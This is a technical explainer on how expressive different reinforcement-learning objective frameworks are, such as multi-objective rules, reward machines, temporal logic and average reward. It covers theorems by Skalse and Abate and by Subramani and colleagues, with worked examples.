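Skalse and Abate proved a formal version of this claim in a paper that also covers attitudes to risk and tasks about what an agent could have done. The result applies to any rule that ranks policies by their expected returns J₁, …, Jₖ on k given rewards, even one that ranks a policy lower for doing better on every objective.

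They prove that if any Markov reward produces the same policy ordering as the rule, then so does a weighted sum of the given rewards, w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ. So if no choice of weights works, no other Markov reward will work in the same environment.

A non-linear rule can still pass this test. For example, cubing J₁ + J₂ changes the policies' scores but not their ranking, so the reward R₁ + R₂ produces the same ranking. A rule fails only if no weighted sum ranks the policies in the same order.

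The rule that maximises the minimum fails in almost the simplest environment possible. There is one state, in which action A gives a reward of (1, 0) and action B gives (0, 1), and the discount factor is 0.9. A policy that chooses A with probability p has expected returns of 10p and 10(1 − p):

| Probability of A | Expected returns | Minimum | Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
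| 0 | (0, 10) | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.25 | (2.5, 7.5) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | (7.5, 2.5) | 2.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 1 | (10, 0) | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The minimum is highest for the even mixture and falls to 0 for either pure policy. A weighted sum has the value 10w₂ + 10(w₁ − w₂)p, which is a straight line in p. If w₁ is larger, the line rises and always choosing A is best. If w₂ is larger, it falls and always choosing B is best. If the weights are equal, the line is flat and every policy ties, so no weights make the even mixture strictly best.

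### Why the proof works

The proof relies on ties between policies. Suppose some Markov reward R reproduces a rule's ranking. The rule uses only the k expected returns, so it ranks two policies equally whenever they have the same expected return on every objective. R must then give those two policies the same expected return.

Suppose we add a third action, C, with a reward of (0.5, 0.5). Always choosing C gives expected returns of (5, 5), as does the even mixture of A and B, so R must rank these two policies equally. If R assigns a to A, b to B and c to C, then c must equal (a + b)/2. A weighted sum with weight a on the first reward and b on the second gives the same three values, so R must be a weighted sum of the two rewards.

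The general proof applies the same reasoning to occupancy measures, which give a policy's discounted visits to each transition. A change in these visits is neutral if it leaves all k expected returns the same. If a neutral change turns one policy's visits into another's, both policies must have the same expected return under R. Some neutral changes are too large to produce another policy's visits, because they would make the number of visits to some transition negative.

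Skalse and Abate deal with these by scaling them down. They start from a policy whose visits can shift slightly in any direction and still be the visits of some policy. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability has this property. When they scale a neutral change down enough and add it to this policy's visits, the result is the occupancy measure of another policy. R must rank the two policies equally, so the small change adds nothing to expected return under R. Expected return is linear in visits, so the full-sized change adds nothing either. The paper states that every policy has this property, which is false for deterministic policies, but the proof needs only one policy that does.

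Every change that leaves J₁, …, Jₖ unchanged therefore leaves J unchanged too. By a standard result in linear algebra, J must equal w₁J₁ + … + wₖJₖ for some weights, possibly plus a constant that does not affect the ranking.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Skalse and Abate point out that their theorem resembles a result in welfare economics. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), John Harsanyi considered a group whose members have different preferences. Each member's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so do the group's. Harsanyi showed that if the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant.

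Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the reason with fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a fair coin decides whether both get their favourite of these fruits or both get coconuts. In another, the coin decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Ann has a 50% chance of an apple in either lottery, and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. Since neither of them minds which lottery they face, the group must be indifferent too:

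½ U(both) + ½ U(neither) = ½ U(Ann only) + ½ U(Bob only)

If U(neither) is 0, then U(both) = U(Ann only) + U(Bob only). So if an apple for Ann alone is worth 0.3 to the group and a strawberry for Bob alone is worth 0.4, giving both their fruit must be worth 0.7. This equation has the same form as the one that made the cleaning robot's ranking impossible.

In Skalse and Abate's version, the reward functions replace the group's members, trajectories replace outcomes, and the single Markov reward replaces the group. They stress that their theorem does not simply follow from Harsanyi's. As they state it, Harsanyi's theorem assumes a finite set of outcomes and applies the indifference condition to every lottery over them. But an environment can have infinitely many trajectories, and its policies can produce only some of the possible lotteries over them.

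A more general version of Harsanyi's theorem, from De Meyer and Mongin's *A note on affine aggregation* (1995), closes this gap. It requires only that the set of possible scores be convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. The set of outcomes can therefore be infinite, and not every lottery has to be available. The scores of stationary policies form a convex set because, for any weighted average of two policies' discounted visits, there is a stationary policy with exactly those visits. Applying this result to the scores (J, J₁, …, Jₖ) of all stationary policies gives Skalse and Abate's theorem.

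De Meyer and Mongin also show that the indifference condition alone allows negative weights. If the group must also rank one option at least as high as another whenever every member does, no weight can be negative. If making one member better off without harming anyone must also count as an improvement, every weight is positive. Skalse and Abate impose neither of these additional conditions, so their weights can have any sign.

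Harsanyi treats the axioms as reasonable and concludes that a group should add up its members' utilities. Skalse and Abate use similar mathematics, but they treat many non-additive rules as reasonable and conclude that Markov rewards are too limited. A defender of scalar reward can side with Harsanyi and reject the non-additive rules. Maximising the minimum, for instance, breaks the independence axiom. Always choosing A and always choosing B both score 0, so independence requires a coin toss between them to be no better than either, but the rule scores the coin toss at 5.

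### Four rules and when one reward is enough

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four rules. Each of them needs more than one reward except in special cases:

| Rule | How it ranks policies | When a single Markov reward is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By the first expected return, with later ones only breaking ties | Every reward that distinguishes between policies ranks them in the same order or in exactly the reverse order |
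| Maximise the minimum | By the lowest of the expected returns | The same reward has the lowest expected return under every policy |
| Count satisfied thresholds | By how many expected returns reach their thresholds | Every policy meets the same thresholds |
| Maximise one subject to a floor on another | By the first expected return below the floor, and by the second once the first reaches it | No policy reaches the floor, every policy does, or both rewards rank policies in the same order |

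The one-state environment with actions A and B shows why the last two rules fail. With a threshold of 4 on each reward, a policy meets both if it chooses A with probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and any other policy meets only one. With a floor of 2 on the first reward, the best policy chooses A with probability 0.2 and has expected returns of (2, 8). In both cases a mixture is better than either pure policy, which is impossible if a policy's value is a straight line in p.

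Counting thresholds also fails for a more general reason. With k thresholds, there are at most k + 1 possible scores, but a Markov reward that prefers one policy to another gives a continuous range of scores to the mixtures between them.

The lexicographic rule collapses to the first reward alone in this environment, because the second reward rises exactly when the first falls, so two policies that tie on the first also tie on the second. The rule no longer collapses if we add an action D with a reward of (0, 0). It then ranks always choosing B above always choosing D, because the two tie on the first reward and B does better on the second. But it ranks a policy that chooses A once in 10,000 steps on average and D the rest of the time above always choosing B, since the expected returns are (0.001, 0) against (0, 10).

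A weighted sum agrees with that last comparison only if the first weight is more than 10,000 times the second. The more rarely the policy chooses A, the larger this ratio must be, so no finite ratio works for every policy. A large enough ratio works if the designer compares only deterministic stationary policies, because a finite environment has a finite number of them.

Skalse and Abate leave out another exception to the minimum rule. Suppose the rewards are r and 2r, and r has a positive expected return under some policies and a negative one under others. Neither reward always has the lower expected return, so the paper's condition does not hold. But the minimum still rises whenever the expected return of r rises, so r alone ranks the policies correctly.

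### What the theorem assumes

The theorem holds the environment fixed. The single reward must work with the same states, actions, transitions and discount factor as the original rewards, which must all share that discount factor. Adding running totals to the state creates a different environment, in which a Markov reward can depend on those totals. The theorem still applies if the designer knows every transition probability in the original environment and chooses the reward to fit.

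It also requires the single reward to reproduce the whole ranking of policies, including those that choose actions at random. The conclusion can change if the designer requires less than this. In the example with A and B, equal weights make the even mixture optimal, but they also make every other policy optimal. An agent trained with those weights might learn to always choose A, which has the worst possible minimum.

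The theorem concerns exact reproduction, so it does not show how much harm an approximate reward would do. A weighted sum might correctly rank nearly all the policies an agent is likely to learn. Skalse and Abate leave open whether anyone can bound the worst loss from replacing a multi-objective rule with a single reward.

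## The case that no framework is best: a comparison of seventeen

Skalse and Abate compare a rule over several rewards with a single Markov reward. Designers have many other options, so the limits of Markov rewards don't make several rewards the best replacement. Subramani and colleagues therefore compare seventeen frameworks with one another. For each of the 17 × 17 = 289 ordered pairs, which include each framework paired with itself, they determine whether framework X can produce every ordering of stationary policies that framework Y can, in every finite environment. They conclude that no framework is both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current methods.

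### The seventeen frameworks

People use some of the seventeen, such as Markov rewards and reward machines, to train agents. Others are theoretical. For example, nobody could write down a separate score for every possible trajectory, but a framework that allows this marks the limit of what more practical frameworks can express.

In the table, G is the return of one trajectory, J is the expected return of a policy, and f can be any function that outputs a number. A ranking can be any complete and transitive ordering.

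| Framework | How it scores or ranks a policy |
|---|---|
| Markov reward | J for one reward |
| Average reward | Long-run average reward per step |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a formula is true of the trajectory |
| Reward machine | Expected return when a finite automaton switches the reward function |
| Regularised reward | Expected return minus a penalty that depends on the policy's action probabilities |
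| Inner combination, one reward | Average of f(G) |
| Inner combination, several rewards | Average of f(G₁, …, Gₖ) |
| Function of trajectories | Average of f(trajectory) |
| Outer combination, one reward | f(J) |
| Outer combination, several rewards | f(J₁, …, Jₖ) |
| Function of occupancy measures | f(occupancy measure) |
| Function of trajectory lotteries | f(trajectory lottery) |
| Ranking of expected-return vectors | A ranking of the vectors (J₁, …, Jₖ) |
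| Ranking of occupancy measures | A ranking of the occupancy measures |
| Ranking of trajectory lotteries | A ranking of the trajectory lotteries |
| Function of policies | f(policy) |
| Policy ordering | A ranking of the policies themselves |

Three of the seventeen frameworks are versions of multi-objective RL: inner combination of several rewards, outer combination of several rewards, and a direct ranking of expected-return vectors. Skalse and Abate use the direct ranking.

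### How the frameworks fit together

Subramani and colleagues present their answers as a diagram with the more expressive frameworks higher up. Equally expressive frameworks share a place, and there are three such groups of three, so the seventeen frameworks take up only eleven places.

Markov reward, average reward and linear temporal logic are at the bottom of the expressivity ordering, and each can express something the other two cannot. Reward machines, regularised rewards and outer combination of one reward can all express everything a Markov reward can, and each adds something different.

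Inner combination is more expressive than average reward, temporal logic and reward machines. It is equally expressive with one reward or several, and as expressive as functions of trajectories. Inner combination and regularised reward can each express orderings that the other cannot. The same is true of inner combination and outer combination of one reward.

Outer combination of several rewards is above all the frameworks mentioned so far in the diagram. It is as expressive as functions of occupancy measures and functions of trajectory lotteries. Above this level, the diagram splits into two branches. One contains functions of policies, and the other contains the rankings of expected-return vectors, occupancy measures and trajectory lotteries. Each branch can express orderings that the other cannot. Policy orderings are at the top, since they include every ordering by definition.

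According to the diagram, the answer is yes for 141 of the 289 pairs, including the 17 that compare a framework with itself, and no for the other 148.

### Inner combination can score trajectories in any way

An inner combination uses rewards to score each trajectory and then averages the scores. A function of trajectories also averages scores but assigns them directly, without using rewards, so it is at least as expressive. Less obviously, an inner combination can match it with only one reward, because for any scores the designer wants to give the trajectories, some Markov reward and some function f will produce them.

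The proof uses rewards and a discount factor that give each trajectory a different return. The return therefore identifies the trajectory, and f can map it to the score the designer wants for that trajectory.

The cleaning robot shows how this works. The robot has four possible transitions. Suppose A on the left earns 0, B on the left earns 1, A on the right earns 2 and B on the right earns 3, with a discount factor of 0.1. Each step then adds one decimal digit to the return:

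| Policy | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| AB | 0, 3, 0, 3, … | 0.3030… |
| BA | 1, 2, 1, 2, … | 1.2121… |
| AA | 0, 2, 0, 2, … | 0.2020… |
| BB | 1, 3, 1, 3, … | 1.3131… |

If f is 1 for the returns of AB and BA and 0 for every other return, the owner's two acceptable policies score 1 and the other two score 0. One Markov reward with a suitable f can make this distinction, which one Markov reward alone cannot.

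The same method works in any finite environment if the discount factor is small enough. Suppose there are n transitions with rewards 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1. When two trajectories first differ, their rewards differ by at least 1. Later steps could cancel this difference only if they added up to at least as much. The most they can add up to is

(n − 1)(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = (n − 1)γ/(1 − γ),

which is less than 1 whenever γ is below 1/n. So the two returns can never be equal.

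This limit makes the method impractical. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 transitions, so γ must be below 0.0025. Each step of the trajectory then uses more than eight binary digits, and a standard 64-bit floating-point number has 53 digits of precision, so it could store only about six steps. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that computers have finite precision. In many practical situations, they would rank functions of trajectories as the most expressive of the three, followed by inner combination of several rewards, then inner combination of one.

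The theorem also depends on letting f be any function. Suppose instead that f never falls when a return rises, which is natural if a reward measures something good. The cleaning robot starts on the left, so each of its four deterministic policies produces a single trajectory. AB and BA could then score above AA and BB only if they also had higher returns, and no Markov reward makes this true. Miura's rule from earlier, with a threshold on each of two rewards, satisfies the restriction and still ranks the four policies correctly. Under this restriction, two rewards can therefore express a task that a single reward cannot.

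### Outer combination can score trajectory lotteries in any way

The proof for outer combination uses one reward function per transition, equal to 1 for that transition and 0 for all others. The expected return on that reward is the expected discounted number of times the policy makes the transition, which is one entry of the occupancy measure. Together, the expected returns make up the whole occupancy measure, and f can be any function of it. Outer combination can't use any other information about a policy, because every expected return is a dot product of a reward function with the occupancy measure. Outer combination and functions of occupancy measures are therefore equally expressive.

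They are also as expressive as functions of trajectory lotteries, because the occupancy measure of a stationary policy determines its trajectory lottery. To see why, add up the discounted visits to each state-action pair. A stationary policy chooses an action with the same probability every time it visits a state. As *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) derives in a few lines, the visits to the pair are therefore the visits to the state multiplied by that probability. Dividing one by the other recovers the policy:

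π(a | s) = visits to s in which the policy takes a / all visits to s

Suppose the cleaning robot's occupancy measure has 3.947 visits with A on the left and 1.316 with B on the left. The robot then chooses A there with probability 3.947/(3.947 + 1.316) = 0.75. For a state the policy never visits, the formula gives 0/0 and doesn't determine the policy's choices, but those choices don't affect its trajectories. The choices in the other states, together with the environment, determine the probability of every trajectory. This correspondence is a standard result, which *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) takes from Martin Puterman's textbook on MDPs.

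Subramani and colleagues prove the same step slightly differently, by comparing how often two actions lead to the same next state. Their ratio divides by zero if one of the actions never leads there. Dividing by all visits to the state instead avoids the problem, so the theorem still holds.

The step requires stationary policies. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) shows that a history-dependent policy has the same occupancy measure as some stationary policy, even though the two may produce different trajectories.

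### How outer combination imitates inner combination

Outer combination can express everything that inner combination can, because f can recover the policy from the occupancy measure. Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, A and B, and a trajectory scores 1 if its first two actions differ and 0 otherwise. This is an inner objective because it averages trajectory scores. A policy that chooses A with probability p has an average score of 2p(1 − p), which f can compute by recovering p from the occupancy measure. The score is 0.375 when p is 0.25 and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p is 0.5.

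To express this by outer combination, let the reward be 1 for A and 0 for B, with a discount factor of 0.9. The expected return J is 10p, so p is J/10. The function f(J) = 2(J/10)(1 − J/10) therefore gives every policy the same score as the inner objective.

In a larger environment, f would have to recover all the action probabilities, compute the trajectory lottery and average the scores over it. This is allowed in a comparison of expressivity because the designer may choose a different f for each environment. But f then contains a complete model of the environment, and the rewards only identify the policy to evaluate.

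A more practical approach is to restrict f. In convex reinforcement learning, the objective must be a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the occupancy measure. For example, the agent might try to minimize the squared distance between its pattern of visits and a target pattern.

### Why outer combination needs several rewards

The number of rewards matters for outer combination, but not for inner combination if f is unrestricted. In an environment with one state and three actions, A, B and C, suppose the designer wants the agent to keep using all three. Any policy that gives each action a positive probability should then rank above any policy that leaves one out.

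Inner combination can express this by scoring a trajectory 1 if all three actions eventually appear and 0 otherwise. If each action has positive probability, the agent will use all three with probability 1 over an infinite trajectory.

Outer combination of one reward scores a policy by applying a function f to its expected return, and it cannot express this preference. Suppose actions A, B and C earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the discount factor is 0.9. Always choosing B and choosing each action a third of the time both have an expected return of 10, so f must give them the same score. Other reward values lead to the same problem. If all three differ, some mixture of all three actions has the same expected return as always choosing the middle one. If two are equal, the agent can drop one of those two actions and use the other more often without changing its expected return.

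Giving each action its own reward solves the problem, because f can depend on whether all three expected returns are positive. This is the clearest advantage of multi-objective RL in the comparison, since f is unrestricted in both frameworks and only the number of rewards differs.

The general proof uses one reward per transition, or 400 in the environment with 10 states and 4 actions. Subramani and colleagues note that a designer may be unable to specify that many rewards, or an algorithm may be unable to optimise them. If the designer knows the transition probabilities, far fewer are enough. There are 40 state-action pairs, and each of the 10 states has one equation linking the visits that enter it to the visits that leave it. That leaves 30 independent numbers, so 30 suitable rewards determine the whole occupancy measure. This is still many more than the two or three objectives in most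 of the examples so far.

### A minimum probability

Outer combination can also express preferences that inner combination cannot. Suppose a customs office wants each lorry to have at least a 50% chance of being searched, and the agent's only decision in each episode is whether to search. If a search earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the expected return is the probability of a search. The office can then set f to 1 when the expected return is at least 0.5, and to 0 otherwise.

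| Probability of a search | Score by outer combination | Average score if a search is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows one attempt at an inner objective. It fails because it always prefers more searches, and no other inner objective does better. There are only two trajectories, so an inner objective consists of two numbers, u(search) and u(no search). The office is indifferent between searching every lorry and searching half of them, which requires

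u(search) = ½ u(search) + ½ u(no search).

This is true only if the two numbers are equal. But then a policy that never searches scores the same as one that always searches, and the office wanted the first to score lower.

A probability is a property of the whole lottery, so it cannot be observed in a single trajectory. A lorry is either searched or not, and neither result shows whether the chance of a search was 50%. An inner objective evaluates each result separately, so it cannot specify how likely a result should be.

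Unlike the coding argument, this example needs only a simple f and a single reward. It also works if f must be continuous and never decrease. The office could replace the score that jumps at 0.5 with the smaller of J and 0.5, which rises steadily up to the threshold and then stays level. The same equation would still rule out an inner version.

It also settles 63 of the 289 questions. Seven frameworks are at most as expressive as inner combination, and nine are at least as expressive as outer combination of one reward. If any of the seven could express everything that any of the nine can, then inner combination could express the customs office's preference, which it can't. So the answer is no for all 7 × 9 = 63 pairs.

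### Rankings that no numbers can represent

The third version of multi-objective RL drops f and ranks the vectors of expected returns directly. By the same arguments as before, it is equally expressive whether it ranks expected-return vectors, occupancy measures or trajectory lotteries. It can express everything that outer combination can, since scores always produce a ranking. It can also express some rankings that no scores produce, the standard example being a lexicographic ranking.

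Suppose an agent makes two choices, first between A and C, then between B and D. One reward function gives 1 for A, a second gives 1 for B, and both give 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99. If the agent chooses A with probability p and B with probability q, its expected returns are p and 0.99q. The lexicographic rule ranks the policy with the higher p first and uses q only to break ties.

As the earlier example with action D showed, no weighted sum can reproduce a rule like this, because no weight on the first reward is large enough for every policy. Subramani and colleagues prove that no other function f works either.

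To see why, suppose some f did work. For each value of p from 0 to 1, the scores of the policies with q = 0 and q = 1 are the ends of a range. This range has a positive length because the rule ranks the policy with q = 1 higher. The ranges for two different values of p cannot overlap, because every policy with the higher p ranks above every policy with the lower one. Each range contains at least one fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so we can pick a different fraction for every value of p.

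But there are not enough fractions. We can arrange all the fractions in an endless list, with a first, a second, a third and so on. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no such list can contain every number from 0 to 1, so the function f cannot exist. Functions of policies fail for the same reason, since they also have to give every policy a number.

This gap between direct rankings and outer combination has little practical importance. A computer can store only finitely many different probabilities, so it can represent only finitely many policies in a given environment. Any ranking of a finite set can be turned into scores by numbering its members from worst to best. The scores may still be awkward to work with, and designers may have other reasons to state a lexicographic rule directly. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proposes an axiomatic framework for MDPs with lexicographic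 objectives.

### Choices the agent never faces

Even a direct ranking of expected-return vectors has to treat some different policies as equal. Suppose a robot starts in a hallway, where it can either stay or enter a workshop. In the workshop it can use the tools safely or carelessly, and either choice leaves it there. Two policies can both keep the robot in the hallway forever but differ in whether it would use the tools safely if it were in the workshop.

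Both policies produce the same trajectory, so they have the same expected return on every reward. Any ranking of expected-return vectors, occupancy measures or trajectory lotteries must therefore rank them equally, but a function of policies can assign 1 to the first and 0 to the second. Neither branch near the top of the diagram includes the other, because functions of policies can distinguish policies that differ only in choices the agent never faces, and direct rankings can be lexicographic.

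The designer might prefer the first policy because someone could carry the robot into the workshop, but the environment as specified leaves out that possibility. If the robot has even a tiny chance of starting in the workshop, the two policies have different occupancy measures, and a direct ranking can put the safe one first. If every state has some chance of being the starting state, different policies always have different occupancy measures, so direct rankings can produce every policy ordering.

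### In what sense no framework is best

Policy orderings can express everything, so they would be the best framework if only expressivity mattered. They are impractical, however, because a designer would have to rank every possible policy before training began. The conclusion that no framework is best therefore also depends on how easy the frameworks are to optimise. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive frameworks is tractable in general, but they do not study tractability and list this as a limitation.

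They also acknowledge how much some of their theorems depend on permissive definitions. The equivalence theorem for inner combination needs an arbitrary function f and unlimited precision, and the ones for outer combination and direct rankings need an unlimited number of rewards. They doubt that better definitions would remove the problem, because people can find loopholes in almost any formal definition of an informal idea. Instead, they suggest repeating the comparison under restrictions, such as limiting numerical precision, requiring f to be continuous, increasing or computable, or keeping the number of rewards below the number of transitions.

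The comparison also assumes a fixed discount factor, so it leaves out the scalar rewards with variable discounts that Pitis and Bowling and colleagues derived from axioms. Their exact place in the diagram is unclear, but they are at least as expressive as ordinary Markov rewards, because a fixed discount is a special case of a variable one. They are also no more expressive than inner combination, because a sum of rewards with variable discounts is still a score for each trajectory.

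The more useful result for a designer is that each of five frameworks lower in the diagram can express a policy ordering that none of the other four can. The five are average reward, linear temporal logic, reward machines, regularised reward and outer combination of one reward. Subramani and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to learn several frameworks and choose one to suit the task.

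## Temporal logic, reward machines, average reward and regularised reward compared

Each of these four frameworks changes one part of the Markov reward. Linear temporal logic (LTL) replaces the sum of rewards with a statement that is true or false of the whole trajectory. A reward machine lets the reward depend on earlier events. Average reward drops the discount factor, and regularised reward adds a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities. Each change makes it possible to express new policy orderings, though LTL and average reward can't express some that Markov rewards can.

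### Linear temporal logic

An LTL formula combines simple statements about single steps, such as "the agent takes action A", using the logical operators "and", "or", "not" and "implies" and the temporal operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Each trajectory scores 1 if the formula is true of it and 0 otherwise, so a policy's score is the probability that the formula is true. Abel and Ho compare such languages to classical planning, where a goal is a condition on states of affairs. The temporal operators allow conditions on whole histories.

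*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) lists common patterns, including safety properties ("always P"), liveness properties ("infinitely often P") and stability properties ("eventually always P"). A formula can also require events to happen in a certain order.

Safety properties show most clearly what LTL adds. Suppose a robot works on a landing at the top of some stairs. At each step it can stay on the landing or go over the edge, and once it has fallen it can never get back. The robot earns a reward of 1 for each step that it begins on the landing, and the discount factor is 0.9. The table compares this reward with the formula "the robot never falls":

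| Probability of going over the edge at each step | Discounted return | Long-run average reward | Probability of never falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 9.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 9.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot has a 0.01 probability of falling at each step, it is still on the landing at time t with probability 0.99ᵗ. Its discounted return is therefore 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or 9.17. But 0.99ᵗ shrinks towards 0 as t grows, so "never falls" has probability 0. The long-run average reward is also 0, because the robot spends a finite time on the landing and an infinite time at the bottom.

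LTL and average reward both rank the perfectly safe policy first and all the others equal last. Subramani and colleagues use an environment like this one to prove that no Markov reward can produce that ordering. Expected discounted return changes continuously with the policy, and risky policies can be arbitrarily close to the safe one. If every policy with some risk of falling had the same expected return, the safe policy would therefore have it too and could not rank first.

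Whether the jump is desirable depends on the task. A robot with a 0.0001 probability of falling at each step lasts 10,000 steps on average, yet it scores no higher under the formula than a robot that falls immediately. If every available policy carried some risk of falling at each step, all of them would score 0, even if some were much safer than others.

LTL also cannot express some simple rankings of policies. Suppose an agent in a single state can take action A, B or C, and the designer wants to rank always choosing A first, always choosing B second and always choosing C third. Each of these policies produces only one trajectory, so each scores either 0 or 1, and at least two of the three must tie. A Markov reward of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C gives them expected returns of 10, 0 and −10.

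The limit applies only when both the policy and the environment are deterministic. If either is stochastic, policies can be graded by how likely they are to satisfy the formula, which may be true with probability 0.9 under one policy and 0.5 under another.

A designer can also get more levels of reward by counting how often a specification is satisfied. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) allows this count to be the reward for a trajectory. A courier robot then scores 10 for ten deliveries and 1 for a single delivery, whereas the formula "eventually deliver a parcel" gives a score of 1 in both cases. The rewards still depend on the whole trajectory, and the paper notes that they usually do not break down into a reward for each state and action.

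### Reward machines

Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. A reward machine is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and moves between them in response to events. Each move selects the reward function for that step. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls this a procedural way to specify a goal, because the machine defines how to reward the agent at each step. An LTL formula is declarative because it describes only what should happen.

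Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, give the example of a mining agent that moves around a grid and has to find equipment, then dig up gold or platinum, then carry the ore to a market. If the environment's state is only the agent's position, a Markov reward cannot distinguish delivering ore from arriving with nothing, because both are the same transition. A reward machine has separate states for "has equipment", "has gold" and "has platinum", so it can give a reward of 1 for delivering gold, 1.1 for platinum and 0 for arriving with nothing.

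The reward is Markov again if we treat the environment's state and the machine's state as a single state. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses this property so that the values an agent learns can depend on the machine's state. Comparisons of expressivity keep the original environment and its policies, and identify which additional policy rankings the machine can express.

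One of them is the cleaning robot's ranking from earlier, in which the robot should take different actions in the two rooms. The machine needs three states: one for the start, one for "the last action was A" and one for "the last action was B". It gives a reward of 1 whenever the action differs from the previous one, and 0 otherwise. AB and BA earn 0 on the first step and 1 on every later step, for a return of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. AA and BB earn a return of 0.

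LTL can express the same goal as "always, A is followed by B and B is followed by A". So can the absolute value of one expected return, with the rewards of −1 and +1 from earlier. That method works even if the robot always starts on the left:

| Policy | Reward machine | LTL formula | Expected return | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 9 | 1 | −10 | 10 |
| BA | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| AA | 0 | 0 | −0.53 | 0.53 |
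| BB | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

All three put AB and BA above AA and BB, but they can disagree about policies that choose at random. Subramani and colleagues write their formula without "always", so it tests only the first two actions. This makes no difference to the four policies in the table, which repeat the same two actions forever. But a policy might choose A on the left with probability 0.99 and always choose B on the right. It scores 0.99 without "always" and 0 with it, because it will eventually choose B twice in a row.

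Reward machines cannot produce the ordering on the landing, because they discount their rewards. Suppose the machine's rewards are between −1 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the robot goes over the edge with probability 0.00001 at each step. The robot has less than a 0.001 chance of falling in the first 100 steps, and rewards after those steps change the return by less than 0.0003. The risky policy's expected return is therefore within about 0.02 of the safe policy's. Smaller probabilities of falling bring the two returns still closer, so a machine that ranks all the risky policies equally must also rank the safe policy equal to them.

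*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* describes reward machines as less expressive than LTL because they cannot express specifications over infinite sequences. This seems to conflict with the finding of Subramani and colleagues that each can produce policy orderings the other cannot, but the first work compares specifications and the second compares orderings. LTL can express a statement like "the robot never falls", which no finite part of a trajectory can confirm. But a ranking of policies also depends on numbers, and a reward machine can use any numbers, so it can rank the three policies that LTL cannot.

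### Recent variations on reward machines

A machine with a fixed number of states can count only up to a fixed limit, so it cannot check whether a robot has opened an arbitrary number of valves and then closed exactly as many. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, a memory in which only the top item is accessible. The machine can add an item for each valve the robot opens and remove one for each it closes. Such machines can recognise any deterministic context-free language, a class that includes many kinds of nested structure. Counting reward automata go further by adding counters. With two or more counters they are as powerful as a general-purpose computer, though according to the paper this can greatly increase the resources needed for learning.

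In the stochastic reward machines of Corazza and colleagues, each move produces a probability distribution over rewards instead of a fixed number, so the miner's payment can vary with the purity of the ore and the market price. Corazza and colleagues prove that two machines lead to the same optimal policy if their rewards have the same averages after every sequence of events. Such machines also rank all policies in the same order, because expected return depends only on average rewards. For example, if the payment for platinum is uniformly distributed between 0.9 and 1.3, replacing it with a fixed payment of 1.1 doesn't change the ranking.

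Stochastic machines therefore add no new orderings. They are useful when the agent must infer the machine from noisy rewards, because earlier methods either find no ordinary machine that fits the data or build a very large one that fits the noise.

A third variation uses an automaton to compare trajectories. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) scores a trajectory by how many subgoals it completes in the right order, minus a small penalty for its distance from the next subgoal. It uses the scores only to decide which of two trajectories is better, then fits a reward function to many such comparisons. The designer does not have to choose the size of each reward.

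The comparisons contain less information than a full objective. If one trajectory is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, that does not determine whether the second is better than a coin toss between the other two, so the learned reward has to determine it. Alinejad and colleagues prove that their method finds a nearly optimal policy if the comparisons are consistent, the agent explores enough and the learned reward can express the goal. Because the proof assumes this last condition, it does not show that the learned reward is expressive enough.

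### Average reward

Average reward scores a policy by its expected reward per step over an infinitely long run. It can therefore express a preference about what the agent does forever, regardless of how it got there. Suppose a robot starts in a hall and can take the left or right corridor to its dock. At the dock, it can stay forever or keep returning to the hall. The owner most wants it to stay at the dock and does not mind which corridor it takes there. But if the robot keeps going back and forth forever, the owner would rather it used the left corridor.

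The owner can give rewards of 3 for each step staying at the dock, 2 for taking the left corridor, and 0 for taking the right corridor or returning to the hall. Both policies that stay at the dock average 3. Travelling back and forth averages 1 through the left corridor and 0 through the right. A Markov reward with discounting fails here because a single trip along a corridor affects the return. The two policies that stay at the dock tie only if the corridors have equal rewards, but then the two that travel back and forth also tie. The example simplifies one from Subramani and colleagues.

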